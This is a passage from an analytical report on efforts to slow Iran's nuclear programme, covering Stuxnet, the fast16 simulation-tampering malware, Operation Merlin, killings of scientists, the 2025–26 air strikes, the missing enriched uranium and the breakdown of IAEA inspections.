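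The attackers may also have benefited from being discovered. Gus Weiss had hoped the KGB would distrust everything it stole, and Zetter's Zero Day describes a similar effect at Natanz, where engineers began to suspect sabotage whenever equipment misbehaved. In mid-November 2010 Iran stopped enrichment there for a time without explaining why. Albright and colleagues thought Iran might have been repairing damage or removing the software. The stockpile kept growing in the following years, so distrust cannot have held up production for long, although it may have made the work slower and more expensive.

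Iran also built up its own ability to attack computers. The Cato Institute states as fact that Stuxnet motivated Iranian attacks on American banks and on Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, called Iran's retaliation probably the most destructive attack the private sector had seen. The order of events fits revenge for Stuxnet, but Iran also faced tighter sanctions on its banks and oil exports, which would explain the choice of targets at least as well. Stuxnet may have sped up a cyber programme that Iran would have wanted anyway.

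### fast16 and the false calculations

Before Stuxnet reached Natanz, somebody had written a program to falsify the kind of calculations that bomb designers use. Its name, fast16, became public in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service. One leaked file listed software that NSA operators might come across on a target's computer, with advice on what to do about it. For fast16, the advice was that there was nothing to see and that they should carry on.

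Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, found a copy of the program in 2019 but could not work out what it did. He and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk eventually used AI to help decipher it. In April 2026 they published the first public analysis, SentinelLABS's *fast16*. Date stamps in the files point to the summer of 2005. The program altered the results of high-precision calculations in certain engineering software. It also spread through the local network, so that anyone who repeated a calculation on another computer there would get the same wrong answer. Checking the result on a separate system would have exposed the tampering.

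SentinelLABS had not yet identified the tampering's purpose. The security company Symantec did so in *Fast16*, published in May 2026, with help from Albright's institute. The tampering affected two commercial programs that engineers also use to study things like car crashes. It took effect only when the programs were simulating high explosives compressing a very dense material, which Symantec identified as uranium. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction, and designers run these simulations to find out whether the explosives will compress the core enough.

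The code supported up to ten versions of the simulation software. Symantec infers from this that the operation lasted for years and that the attackers kept track of which version their targets were using. The attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had blamed the new software for their strange results and gone back to the old one.

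It is less clear what those results looked like. Albright told Zetter Zero Day that they would have been slightly too low, so that engineers would believe their designs were failing and waste time fixing a nonexistent fault. Two Symantec researchers told Zetter much the same. But Symantec's own report leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or mere anomalies.

Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* (2026), by a security researcher who is not a physicist, argues that fast16 would have made simulation results look too good. It examines a video of an Iranian simulation that Israel's prime minister showed in 2018. The simulated design performs better than the researcher thinks Iran could have managed, and he asks whether fast16 was responsible but leaves the answer to experts. In Symantec's test of one part of fast16, the tampered simulation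 overstated the compression, which gives this reading some support.

A false failure would make a team keep changing a design that is already good enough, while a false success could lead it to accept a bad design and discover the mistake only in a physical test, if it ever held one. Albright doubts that faulty results got as far as real equipment. Wrong results are harder to spot than a broken centrifuge because they leave no debris, and a country new to this kind of work had little reliable data to check them against. Corrupted AI training would pose the same difficulty.

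Nobody has proved that Iran was the target. Albright infers that it was from the timing, the focus on uranium and evidence that Iranians were using both programs in those years, but he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Both had built reactors to make plutonium, so malware aimed at uranium designs fits them less well. Zetter Zero Day describes nuclear experts as certain that it was Iran. The analysis by Albright's institute in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* more cautiously calls Iran "a credible target".

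The case for an American origin is also indirect. A note telling NSA operators not to worry about fast16 suggests that the agency or an ally made it, and the nuclear expertise in the code points to an advanced country. In *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear*, a report for American public radio, Fountain (2026) writes that the CIA and the NSA declined to comment and that the Israeli military did not respond.

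The effect of fast16 is unknown. Researchers have found only one version of it, and no engineer has publicly described what it did to a project. If the target was Iran, there are reasons to think it delayed a bomb very little. Albright believes that Iran's weapons research continued after 2003 on a much smaller scale, mostly as computer simulation, and already suffered from design problems and gaps in scientific knowledge. Iran had also not yet produced enriched uranium in quantity, so even with a finished design it would have had to wait years for the material.

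## Did killings, explosions and faulty parts slow Iran?

Around the time fast16 was written, somebody was also tampering with the equipment that Iran bought for Natanz. Few suppliers would openly sell Iran what an enrichment plant needs, so Iran used middlemen, and foreign agencies could intercept the goods in transit. In April 2006 about 50 centrifuges broke after their power supply failed. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy agency, later said that somebody had manipulated the imported equipment.

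Iran had only just begun to enrich uranium, and the 50 broken centrifuges equalled nearly a third of a 164-machine cascade. But three and a half years later it had 8,692 centrifuges installed, so the loss mattered little in the long run. Aghazadeh also said that his staff now checked every imported instrument before using it. Gus Weiss had hoped to make the KGB do the same, and the checks may have delayed Iran more than the broken centrifuges did.

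### The CIA's flawed blueprints

The CIA had earlier tried to plant a fault in the design of the bomb itself. In Operation Merlin, named after the Russian nuclear engineer who carried it out, the agency gave Iran deliberately flawed drawings for part of a nuclear weapon. According to DW, the agency hoped Iran would spend years developing parts that could never work.

The preparation took more than three years. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling* gives the timetable from court testimony. The CIA began in the summer of 1996, and its experts took nine months to work out a functional design from Russian information. A national laboratory then spent eight months adding and testing flaws, after which other American experts examined the drawings as an adversary might. Merlin went to Vienna to deliver the drawings in early 2000. AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin'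 testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reports that he had trouble finding the Iranians' address.

The journalist James Risen, who revealed the operation in a 2006 book, argued that it was more likely to help Iran than to hurt it. According to Business Insider's *Here's The Story Of A Spectacular CIA Screw-Up*, he reasoned that Iran had capable scientists and had already obtained blueprints from Pakistan, so it could compare the two sets of plans, find the mistake and learn from the rest. Risen also wrote that Merlin had noticed a flaw and hinted at it in a letter he left with the drawings.

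The objection has a limit, because a country that already has a sound blueprint has less to gain from a flawed one. The Russian design could still have contained something that the Pakistani one lacked. But nobody has shown that Iran built anything from the Russian drawings, corrected or not. The drawings also concerned a part of the work that was not holding Iran up in 2000, when it had no highly enriched uranium for a bomb. So any delay or help was probably small.

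The operation did have an unintended drawback. Its details became public when a court convicted Sterling, a former CIA officer, of leaking them to Risen. The Jerusalem Post's *CIA sting against Iran's nuclear program could prompt IAEA reassessment* cites a Bloomberg report that the IAEA might have to review its evidence about Iran's weapons work. An inspector who knows that one government has planted false nuclear documents has reason to question whether other documents are real.

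### When is a scientist a bottleneck?

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, three with bombs and one by shooting. In November 2020, attackers used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim these attacks. In June 2025, at the start of its air war, Israel killed at least 14 scientists and took responsibility. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) called the first nine of them "significant knowledge centers" in the project.

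Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* draws on nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed weapons scientists. It concludes that such attacks may delay a programme but are unlikely to end it, and may make the targeted state want a bomb more. It counts ten Iranians killed between 2007 and the 2025 war. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six, and judges that Iran managed those losses in the long term.

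Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, a period that includes the first four killings. But Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, both killed in 2010, had been leaders of the Amad Plan, Iran's organised effort to design a weapon, which ended in 2003. Their deaths would probably not have slowed enrichment, so the growth is weaker evidence that the killings failed than it seems.

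Losing a person delays a programme only if the person's work is holding up the rest and nobody else can take it over in time. If a successor needs two years to learn the job but the programme must wait three years for its fissile material, the loss causes no delay. In 2010 Iran was years from having weapons-grade uranium, so it could do without a weapon designer more easily than in June 2025, when it had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

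Iran had also prepared for such losses. In 2003 the Amad Plan's leaders discussed how to preserve their work after the programme shrank, according to meeting notes in the nuclear archive that Israeli agents stole in 2018. Alimohammadi told his colleagues to document everything and keep their best staff. The leaders moved some of the research into universities, where it could pass as ordinary science and train people for later. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who survived a bombing in 2010, became head of the atomic energy agency the following year.

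The Institute makes a good case that the 2025 killings did more harm. Of the 11 scientists on Israel's list, at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, and their average age was 60. Six had expertise in explosives and four in the device that starts the chain reaction. Killing one of six specialists leaves five who can do his work, but killing all six together removes the replacements too. Secrecy makes the loss worse, because leaders who fear spies let very few people see how all the parts of a programme fit together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the archive and threatened other scientists through social media, and the threats may discourage recruits.

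Ten of the 11 had held university posts, however, and some had supervised dozens of students. The Georgia Tech researchers think there may be thousands more scientists working in Iran. Israel's ambassador to France told AP that the dead "basically had everything in their mind" (*Israel killed at least 14 scientists in attack on Iran's nuclear know-how*, Millennium Post). Other experts replied that decades of work had given Iran reserves of knowledge. Both can be true, since a graduate may know the physics without having seen a complete design. After the 2025 killings, Iran could probably still assemble a competent team, but it would need longer to turn it into a working weapons programme, and much longer if the records were also lost.

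Strikes on people's homes also killed their families and neighbours. Haaretz (2025) cited an Iranian official's report that the attack on one scientist, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, destroyed four homes, killed nine people and injured 33.

### Germans in Egypt

Foreign experts are easier to remove from a weapons programme than local ones. In 1960 Egypt hired German engineers, some of whom had worked on the V-2, to build rockets at a plant outside Cairo called Factory 333. Their leader, Wolfgang Pilz, later said the German group never had more than 20 members, over half of them young engineers and technicians. Egypt showed off the rockets in July 1962. Israel obtained a letter in which Pilz ordered parts for 900 rockets, and Mossad began a campaign known as Operation Damocles.

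*Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler, 2014) reconstructs the events from Austrian, German and Swiss archives. In September 1962 Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the programme, disappeared in Munich. In November a letter bomb badly injured Pilz's secretary, and the next day a parcel bomb killed five Egyptian workers at the factory. In February 1963 a gunman shot at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, but the bullet stuck in his scarf. In March Swiss police arrested two men who had threatened the daughter of another engineer, Paul Goercke. They were an Israeli agent and Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had told Israel that Egypt was planning radioactive warheads and atomic bombs.

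Israel's defence ministry then re-examined the threat, found no evidence of such weapons and called Joklik a charlatan. Isser Harel, the head of Mossad, resigned on 25 March 1963, and the campaign ended.

The Germans mostly left a year or more later. About 100 German specialists left Egypt in spring 1964. The Egyptian government had stopped paying some salaries, and West Germany was offering well-paid work on a European space rocket. Goercke and several colleagues took such jobs, and Pilz followed in 1965. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* quotes the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman as saying that nearly all the scientists accepted German offers, "perhaps in fear for their lives".

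Fear may well have discouraged some of them from renewing their contracts. But aircraft workers were reportedly leaving too, and they had much less to fear, because the known attacks were aimed at the rocket programme and its suppliers. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* cited unconfirmed reports that 120 engineers and skilled workers at an aircraft factory, 60% of its personnel, had given notice. Pay is a better explanation for their leaving, and probably for much of the rocket group's as well.

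Egypt replaced some of its German rocket experts. Informed sources in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* put the number of new German arrivals at more than 120 within a few weeks. But Egypt could not easily replace Pilz. His lawyer confirmed in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts, Seeks to Replace Them* that his departure left no German in a senior post in the missile programme.

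The delayed missiles might never have been much use. According to an American estimate of December 1963, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963), they would carry a 500-pound payload and typically miss by five to ten miles, and their military value "would be trifling". Riegler blames the programme's failure mainly on Egypt's weak industry, which could not make precision parts, and on its shortage of money. In 1965 some Israeli officials took a similar view of the jet fighter that Austrians were building for Egypt. They thought it would be clumsy to stop President Nasser wasting money on bad aircraft when he could buy good ones abroad.

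Iran's scientists were Iranians who taught the next generation. No foreign government could call them home, and sanctions shut them out of most jobs abroad. Israel could frighten or kill them, but it could not lure away a whole team with salaries like those West Germany offered.

### Two attacks on Natanz

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked a hall at Natanz where workers assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran had opened the hall two years before. *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) used satellite images to assess the damage and called the main hall's damage probably irreparable. Israel did not claim the attack. Its foreign minister said Israel's actions in Iran were "better left unsaid", according to the Arms Control Association.

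Iranian officials expected the explosion to delay production of advanced centrifuges by several months (Rouhi, 2020). Outside estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Iran Suffer Nuclear Setback* put the delay in bringing thousands of them into use at up to two years. Natanz was Iran's main site for making them, but not the only one. The explosion did not damage the older centrifuges in the plant's underground halls, so the stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

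The roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, an advanced model, that Iran had installed at Natanz by April 2021 are weak evidence that it had recovered, because it already had about that many in storage under the 2015 nuclear deal. Better evidence comes from Iran's plan, announced in September 2020, to replace the hall with a larger one inside a nearby mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Looking for Evidence of the Construction of Iran's New Centrifuge Assembly* (2020) that the new plant was unlikely to be finished in 2021 because digging takes so long. The explosion therefore probably delayed large-scale centrifuge production by a year or more, and it led Iran to choose a site that would be much harder to attack.

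The next attack, on 11 April 2021, cut the power to the whole Natanz complex. American and Israeli sources said Mossad was responsible, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. David Albright told her the centrifuges were probably the real target, because they can shake themselves apart if they stop suddenly. News reports put the setback at nine months. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, thought Iran could recover in six by leaving the broken machines where they were and installing IR-2ms elsewhere in the hall. Each IR-2m does the work of four IR-1s, so 1,500 of them could replace all 6,000 IR-1s at Natanz.

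Heinonen's figures give an upper limit for the delay. With 6,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms, the plant had the capacity of 10,000 IR-1s. Iran said that the attack had damaged only IR-1s. If the attack broke all of them, the plant lost 60% of its capacity, and the delay would be about 3.6 months if repairs took six months, or 5.4 months if they took nine.

The IAEA's counts point to a smaller loss, at least at first. Iran's stock grew by about 525 kg between early November 2020 and mid-February 2021, but by only about 273 kg from then until late May. At the earlier rate it would have grown by roughly 200 kg more, or about six weeks' growth. The blackout may not explain all of that shortfall, because enriching uranium further leaves less of it by weight. But these figures end in May, when repairs were still under way, so they leave out any later loss.

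### Did sabotage push Iran to enrich further?

Each of the later attacks came shortly before an important step in Iran's programme. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20%, more advanced centrifuges and, unless sanctions eased, less access for inspectors. Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of unwanted uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. That number falls to four at 20% enrichment, about 0.7 at 60% and about 0.1 at 90%, which is weapons grade, so most of the unwanted atoms are removed well before that level.

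Iran had begun to expand its programme before these attacks, so they cannot have started the expansion. Under the 2015 deal, Iran had accepted limits in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then broke them one after another from July 2019, a year before the explosion at Natanz.

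It could still have pushed that expansion further. The December 2020 law was already in draft when Fakhrizadeh was killed, and its demands were about oil and banking sanctions. President Rouhani's government opposed it as harmful to diplomacy. The killing probably made the law harder to block and brought the vote forward.

There is better evidence that sabotage influenced Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60%. Iranian officials called the decision a response to the blackout, and the law had not required that level. But the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had already said in February 2021 that Iran might go to 60% if it needed to. Talks on reviving the deal had also just begun in Vienna, and a higher enrichment level gave Iran something to trade. Without the blackout, Iran might have taken the same step later or kept it as a threat.

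Timing alone is a poor guide to why Iran expanded its programme. Iran first enriched uranium to 20% in February 2010, a month after Alimohammadi's murder, but the more obvious cause was the failure of talks about buying fuel for a research reactor. The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal best explains why the programme grew after 2019. Sabotage probably affected when Iran took some steps and, in April 2021, how highly it enriched uranium.

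### The 2015 deal as a yardstick

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The deal let it keep about 6,100 centrifuges, use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, and keep 300 kg of the gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%. The Obama administration estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to at least a year.

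| Event | Centrifuges put out of use | Enriched uranium removed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty power supply, 2006 | About 50 | None |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 | None |
| Blackout, April 2021 | Unknown, at most about 6,000 | None |
| Nuclear deal, from January 2016 | About 13,000 | About 9,700 kg |

The deal put more centrifuges out of use than all these attacks together, even if the blackout broke every IR-1 at Natanz. It was the only one of the four that removed uranium Iran had already enriched, and it let inspectors check the results. Iran gained much in return, including sanctions relief and acceptance of some enrichment on its soil, and several of the deal's limits would have expired after 10 to 15 years.

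The deal was also easier to reverse than the table suggests. Iran stored the surplus centrifuges and could reinstall them, whereas it could not reuse a smashed rotor. The main limits held for three and a half years. By November 2020, Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown to about 2,440 kg, 12 times the limit of about 203 kg (the uranium in the 300 kg of gas that the deal allowed). That was still much less than Iran had before the deal.

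People who defend the sabotage argue that there would have been no deal without it. They say that breaking centrifuges and killing scientists gave sanctions time to work, showed Iran that it would suffer for pursuing a bomb, and persuaded Israel to put off an air strike that would have ended any talks. The argument about Israel is the most plausible. If Israeli leaders believed that covert action was working, they had less reason to bomb Iran in 2011 or 2012, however much it had actually delayed the programme.

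Iran's demands in the talks suggest that sanctions mattered more than sabotage. An oil embargo and banking restrictions cut its oil exports by roughly half in 2012, and Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 promising to get the sanctions lifted. In the agreement that followed, Iran accepted nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief. An annex also offered Iran training to protect its nuclear sites against sabotage, but this was minor compared with the economic terms.

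The blackout of April 2021 does not fit the argument, because Iran had already returned to talks by then. Albright read it as a signal that Israel would not accept a return to the old deal. Some Iranian lawmakers demanded that their government leave the talks, but Mohammad Javad Zarif, the foreign minister, said the attack would "strengthen our position in the negotiations". The talks continued into 2022 but did not revive the deal.

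## What did the air strikes of 2025 and 2026 do to Iran's programme?

Iran kept enriching uranium after the 2022 talks failed. By June 2025 it had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, nearly 50% more than before the 2015 deal, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, a city in central Iran with a large nuclear complex, and agreed to an immediate inspection. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing early that morning, and no inspector has yet seen the plant.

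### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel continued its attacks until 24 June. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. *Pentagon*, a report by Benson (2025), puts the American force at more than 125 aircraft, including tankers and fighters. According to Space War's *US strikes set back Iran nuclear program by up to two years* (2025), bombers dropped GBU-57s, very heavy bombs designed to reach buried targets, on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

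The strikes affected seven facilities holding nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). One was Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Two were at Natanz, which had a large underground enrichment plant and a smaller pilot plant. The other four were at Isfahan, where workers made reactor fuel and converted uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The strikes also hit an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities, including the Bushehr power station, were unaffected.

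The National reported that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running before the war. The Institute for Science and International Security put the loss at nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That is more than 20 times the number Stuxnet broke, and about 9,000 more than the nuclear deal took out of use. Nobody has been inside the halls to count the wreckage, so the true figure could be lower, but no other attack on a nuclear programme has destroyed nearly as many centrifuges.

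The strikes do not seem to have spread radioactive material beyond the three sites. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said on 23 June that Iran had reported no rise in radiation outside them, according to UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* (2025).

### Months or years?

An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, leaked within two days of the American strikes. It concluded that the strikes had delayed Iran by only months, according to a CNN report published by WSVN (*Early US intel assessment suggests strikes on Iran did not destroy nuclear*). The DIA based the assessment on the military's own damage report, and the findings could still change as more intelligence came in. Sources told ABC that the worst damage seemed to be above ground (My Central Oregon's *Early US intel assessment finds strikes set back Iran's nuclear program*).

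President Trump rejected the assessment, and within ten days two governments had issued several others that were more optimistic. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* presents them together.

| Who made the estimate | Delay | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | Months | Damage mostly above ground, with the uranium and most centrifuges intact |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | "Years" | Time to rebuild the three bombed sites |
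| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Combined effect of Israeli and American strikes on Iran's ability to build a weapon |
| Pentagon | One to two years, probably nearer two | Internal assessments, not published |
| Institute for Science and International Security | No figure, but "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants | Loss of nearly 22,000 centrifuges |

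A Pentagon spokesman gave no evidence for his estimate that the 2025 strikes set Iran's programme back by up to two years, according to a Reuters report in The Algemeiner, *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025). *Iran's nuclear program knocked back 'closer to 2 years,' Pentagon says* (Flaherty and Luna, ABC, 2025) described the estimate as significantly more optimistic than the IAEA's view.

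The DIA now looks wrong about the centrifuges but mostly right about the uranium, which matters more for how soon Iran could have a bomb. Gabbard was talking about rebuilding an industry, and a government that wanted only a few weapons would not need to rebuild all of it.

Iran has two ways to get weapons-grade uranium. It could rebuild a large plant and start from its low-enriched stock, or it could equip a small plant and enrich its 60% uranium a little further. The strikes took out all the known capacity, so the first route is delayed by the full rebuilding time, which can reasonably be described as "years". But suppose, with invented numbers, that a large plant takes four years to rebuild and a small one takes eight months to equip. The first batch of weapons-grade uranium would then be eight months away, whether the bombs had destroyed 10,000 centrifuges or 22,000.

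How long the shorter route would take depends on whether Iran has spare centrifuges. The IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble them, so it cannot say how many exist outside the bombed plants. Other losses would slow both routes. Making a bomb requires converting the gas to uranium metal, and Israel bombed the conversion plant at Isfahan. Israel also killed at least 14 scientists. In November 2025 Grossi said that Iran still had the knowledge and material for "a few nuclear weapons" but would need time to rebuild its industry (Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025)).

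The IAEA had no credible sign that Iran was running a coordinated weapons programme in 2025, so these estimates can only describe how much longer Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. The strikes probably set Iran's industrial capacity back by years. The delay to a first weapon could be much shorter, and nobody outside Iran can estimate it reliably.

### The war that began in February 2026

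The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. Technical talks were to follow in Vienna the next week.

The IAEA saw in commercial satellite images that the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz were damaged and the heavy water plant at Khondab was severely damaged. At Bushehr, a structure about 350 metres from an operating power reactor was damaged. Before most of these attacks, Grossi had said that further strikes on the badly damaged sites carried little risk of a nuclear disaster, though they might cause chemical poisoning. Hitting an operating power reactor is much more dangerous because its core is full of highly radioactive fuel.

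The new strikes could do little more to enrichment, because the first campaign had left no known plant running. In June, after three months of war, the IAEA's assessment of the programme had barely changed, according to *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, a Reuters report in The Algemeiner. The Institute for Science and International Security saw a larger effect on Iran's ability to turn uranium into a weapon, which its May 2026 report describes as a major setback from the loss of key sites and staff, according to Vilches Arguello's summary, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. The two findings are compatible because the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, and weapon design can go on in buildings that contain none.

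A ceasefire followed in April. In June the two governments signed a memorandum that was supposed to end the war, but Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, says fighting resumed 15 days later. It has continued on and off since July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*.

### The missing uranium

The IAEA's last figures for Iran's stock of enriched uranium are estimates for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. They include 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had checked 432.9 kg of this and calculated the rest from plant records. By the agency's measure, 44 kg of this material is enough for one weapon if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

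Grossi believes a little over 200 kg of the 60% uranium, enough for four or five weapons, is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. A satellite image from 9 June 2025, four days before the first strikes, shows a truck with 18 blue containers going into one of the tunnels. Grossi told the Associated Press in April 2026 that the uranium had probably stayed there ever since, which he called "our best estimate" (WSOC-TV). Some of the rest is probably at Natanz, and the bombing may have destroyed part of what Iran kept outside Isfahan.

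There are reasons to be less sure. When the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and promised to explain them later (Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). Early in 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, though satellite images can't show what the vehicles were carrying. In March, however, Grossi said that neither his agency nor, as far as he knew, anyone else had seen movement that suggested a transfer.

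Observers also disagree about how badly the tunnels were damaged. The National reported that they were the only target that seemed to have escaped serious damage in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls the complex "heavily damaged". Bombs can block a tunnel entrance without harming anything deep inside, which might account for the difference. In the 2026 war the attackers hit Isfahan less heavily than in 2025.

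The uninspected enrichment plant may be in the same tunnels, where the Institute and some diplomats think Iran meant to put it. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks, but didn't say where it was, whether it still worked or whether it had contained uranium. If the plant is intact and has centrifuges, Iran could have both the uranium and the means to enrich it inside the same mountain. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting in November that it still did not know the plant's exact location.

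Iran also has about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, stored as gas. The largest part, 6,024 kg enriched to up to 5%, contains as much as 300 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the 60% stock does. But enriching it to weapons grade would take a large plant, and Iran no longer has a known one. Wrecking the centrifuges therefore made most of Iran's uranium much less useful for weapons, even the uranium the bombs didn't hit. The 60% stock is the exception, because it needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

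Grossi has discussed with Russia and others how to take the 60% enriched uranium out of Iran. He said that removing it without Iran's agreement would require a major American military operation on hostile ground. Iran had given up most of its enriched uranium at the time under the 2015 deal.

### How bombing ended the inspections

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's nuclear sites almost every day. They counted material, sealed containers and came back to check that the seals were unbroken. The agency calls the result "continuity of knowledge". If a container held 20 kg last month and its seal is unbroken, inspectors do not need to measure it again. After a long gap in the record, they have to find the containers and measure everything again, and they cannot be certain that they have found them all.

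That record was already incomplete. Iran had shut the IAEA out of its centrifuge workshops in 2021, and in May 2025 the agency acknowledged that it had lost continuity of knowledge about parts of the programme, as Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) reports. But inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and check the enriched uranium.

Inspections stopped when the bombing began, and the IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The loss of access might still have been temporary, because on 9 September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. Later that month UN sanctions came back into force at the request of European governments, partly because Iran had not accounted for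 its uranium. In November the IAEA's board criticised Iran again, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

Even then, some inspections continued. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by 27 February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction, but into none of the bombed ones. The attack the next day stopped the visits again. Since then, inspectors have been able to return only to Bushehr.

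On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the size or location of the uranium stock. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency's conclusion that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but 17 months had passed since the strikes of June 2025.

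Iran has a practical reason to keep inspectors out, because a list of what survived, and where, would help its enemies choose their next targets. Iranian officials have accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. In November 2026 Iran criticised Washington for offering up to $20 million for information about Iranian nuclear work, and suggested that the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised that his staff would protect confidential information, but he has to report their findings to member states, including the United States.

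Iran has also said that talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president keeps threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The threats are real, but the NPT still obliges Iran to admit inspectors. Danger to the inspectors doesn't fully explain the refusal either. Grossi said in September that his staff had kept working throughout the war in Ukraine, which he considered a worse war zone (The Jerusalem Post). Uncertainty also helps Iran in negotiations, because uranium that nobody can find gives it more leverage than uranium known to be buried in a collapsed building.

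Iran cites the threat of attack as its reason for refusing inspections, and the United States cites the remaining nuclear risk as its reason for threatening attack, so the deadlock is hard to break. Iraq had to accept inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire after it lost a war in 1991, but Iran has accepted no such terms.

### Has Iran decided to build a bomb?

There is no good public evidence that Iran has rebuilt the damaged facilities or resumed enrichment. In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the IAEA had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" those facilities. NDTV also reports that Gabbard, who has since left office, wrote much the same about enrichment in testimony to Congress earlier that year. Her statement is more credible because it undercut her own government's case for the new war. Iranian officials also said in 2025 that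 the country was no longer enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but the IAEA cannot check this.

Grossi's statement covers only the damaged facilities. A government that wanted to rebuild in secret would be unlikely to do so there, because satellites photograph those sites every day. In November 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security pointed to continuing activity at Pickaxe Mountain, the tunnel complex near Natanz where Iran chose to rebuild its centrifuge assembly hall after the 2020 explosion. The institute called the site a possible place to restart centrifuge work.

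Failure to rebuild is also hard to interpret. Iran may have given up enrichment for now, may fear that any new plant would be bombed, or may lack the money and parts. All three explanations fit the satellite imagery, but only the first would mean that the strikes had changed what Iran wants.

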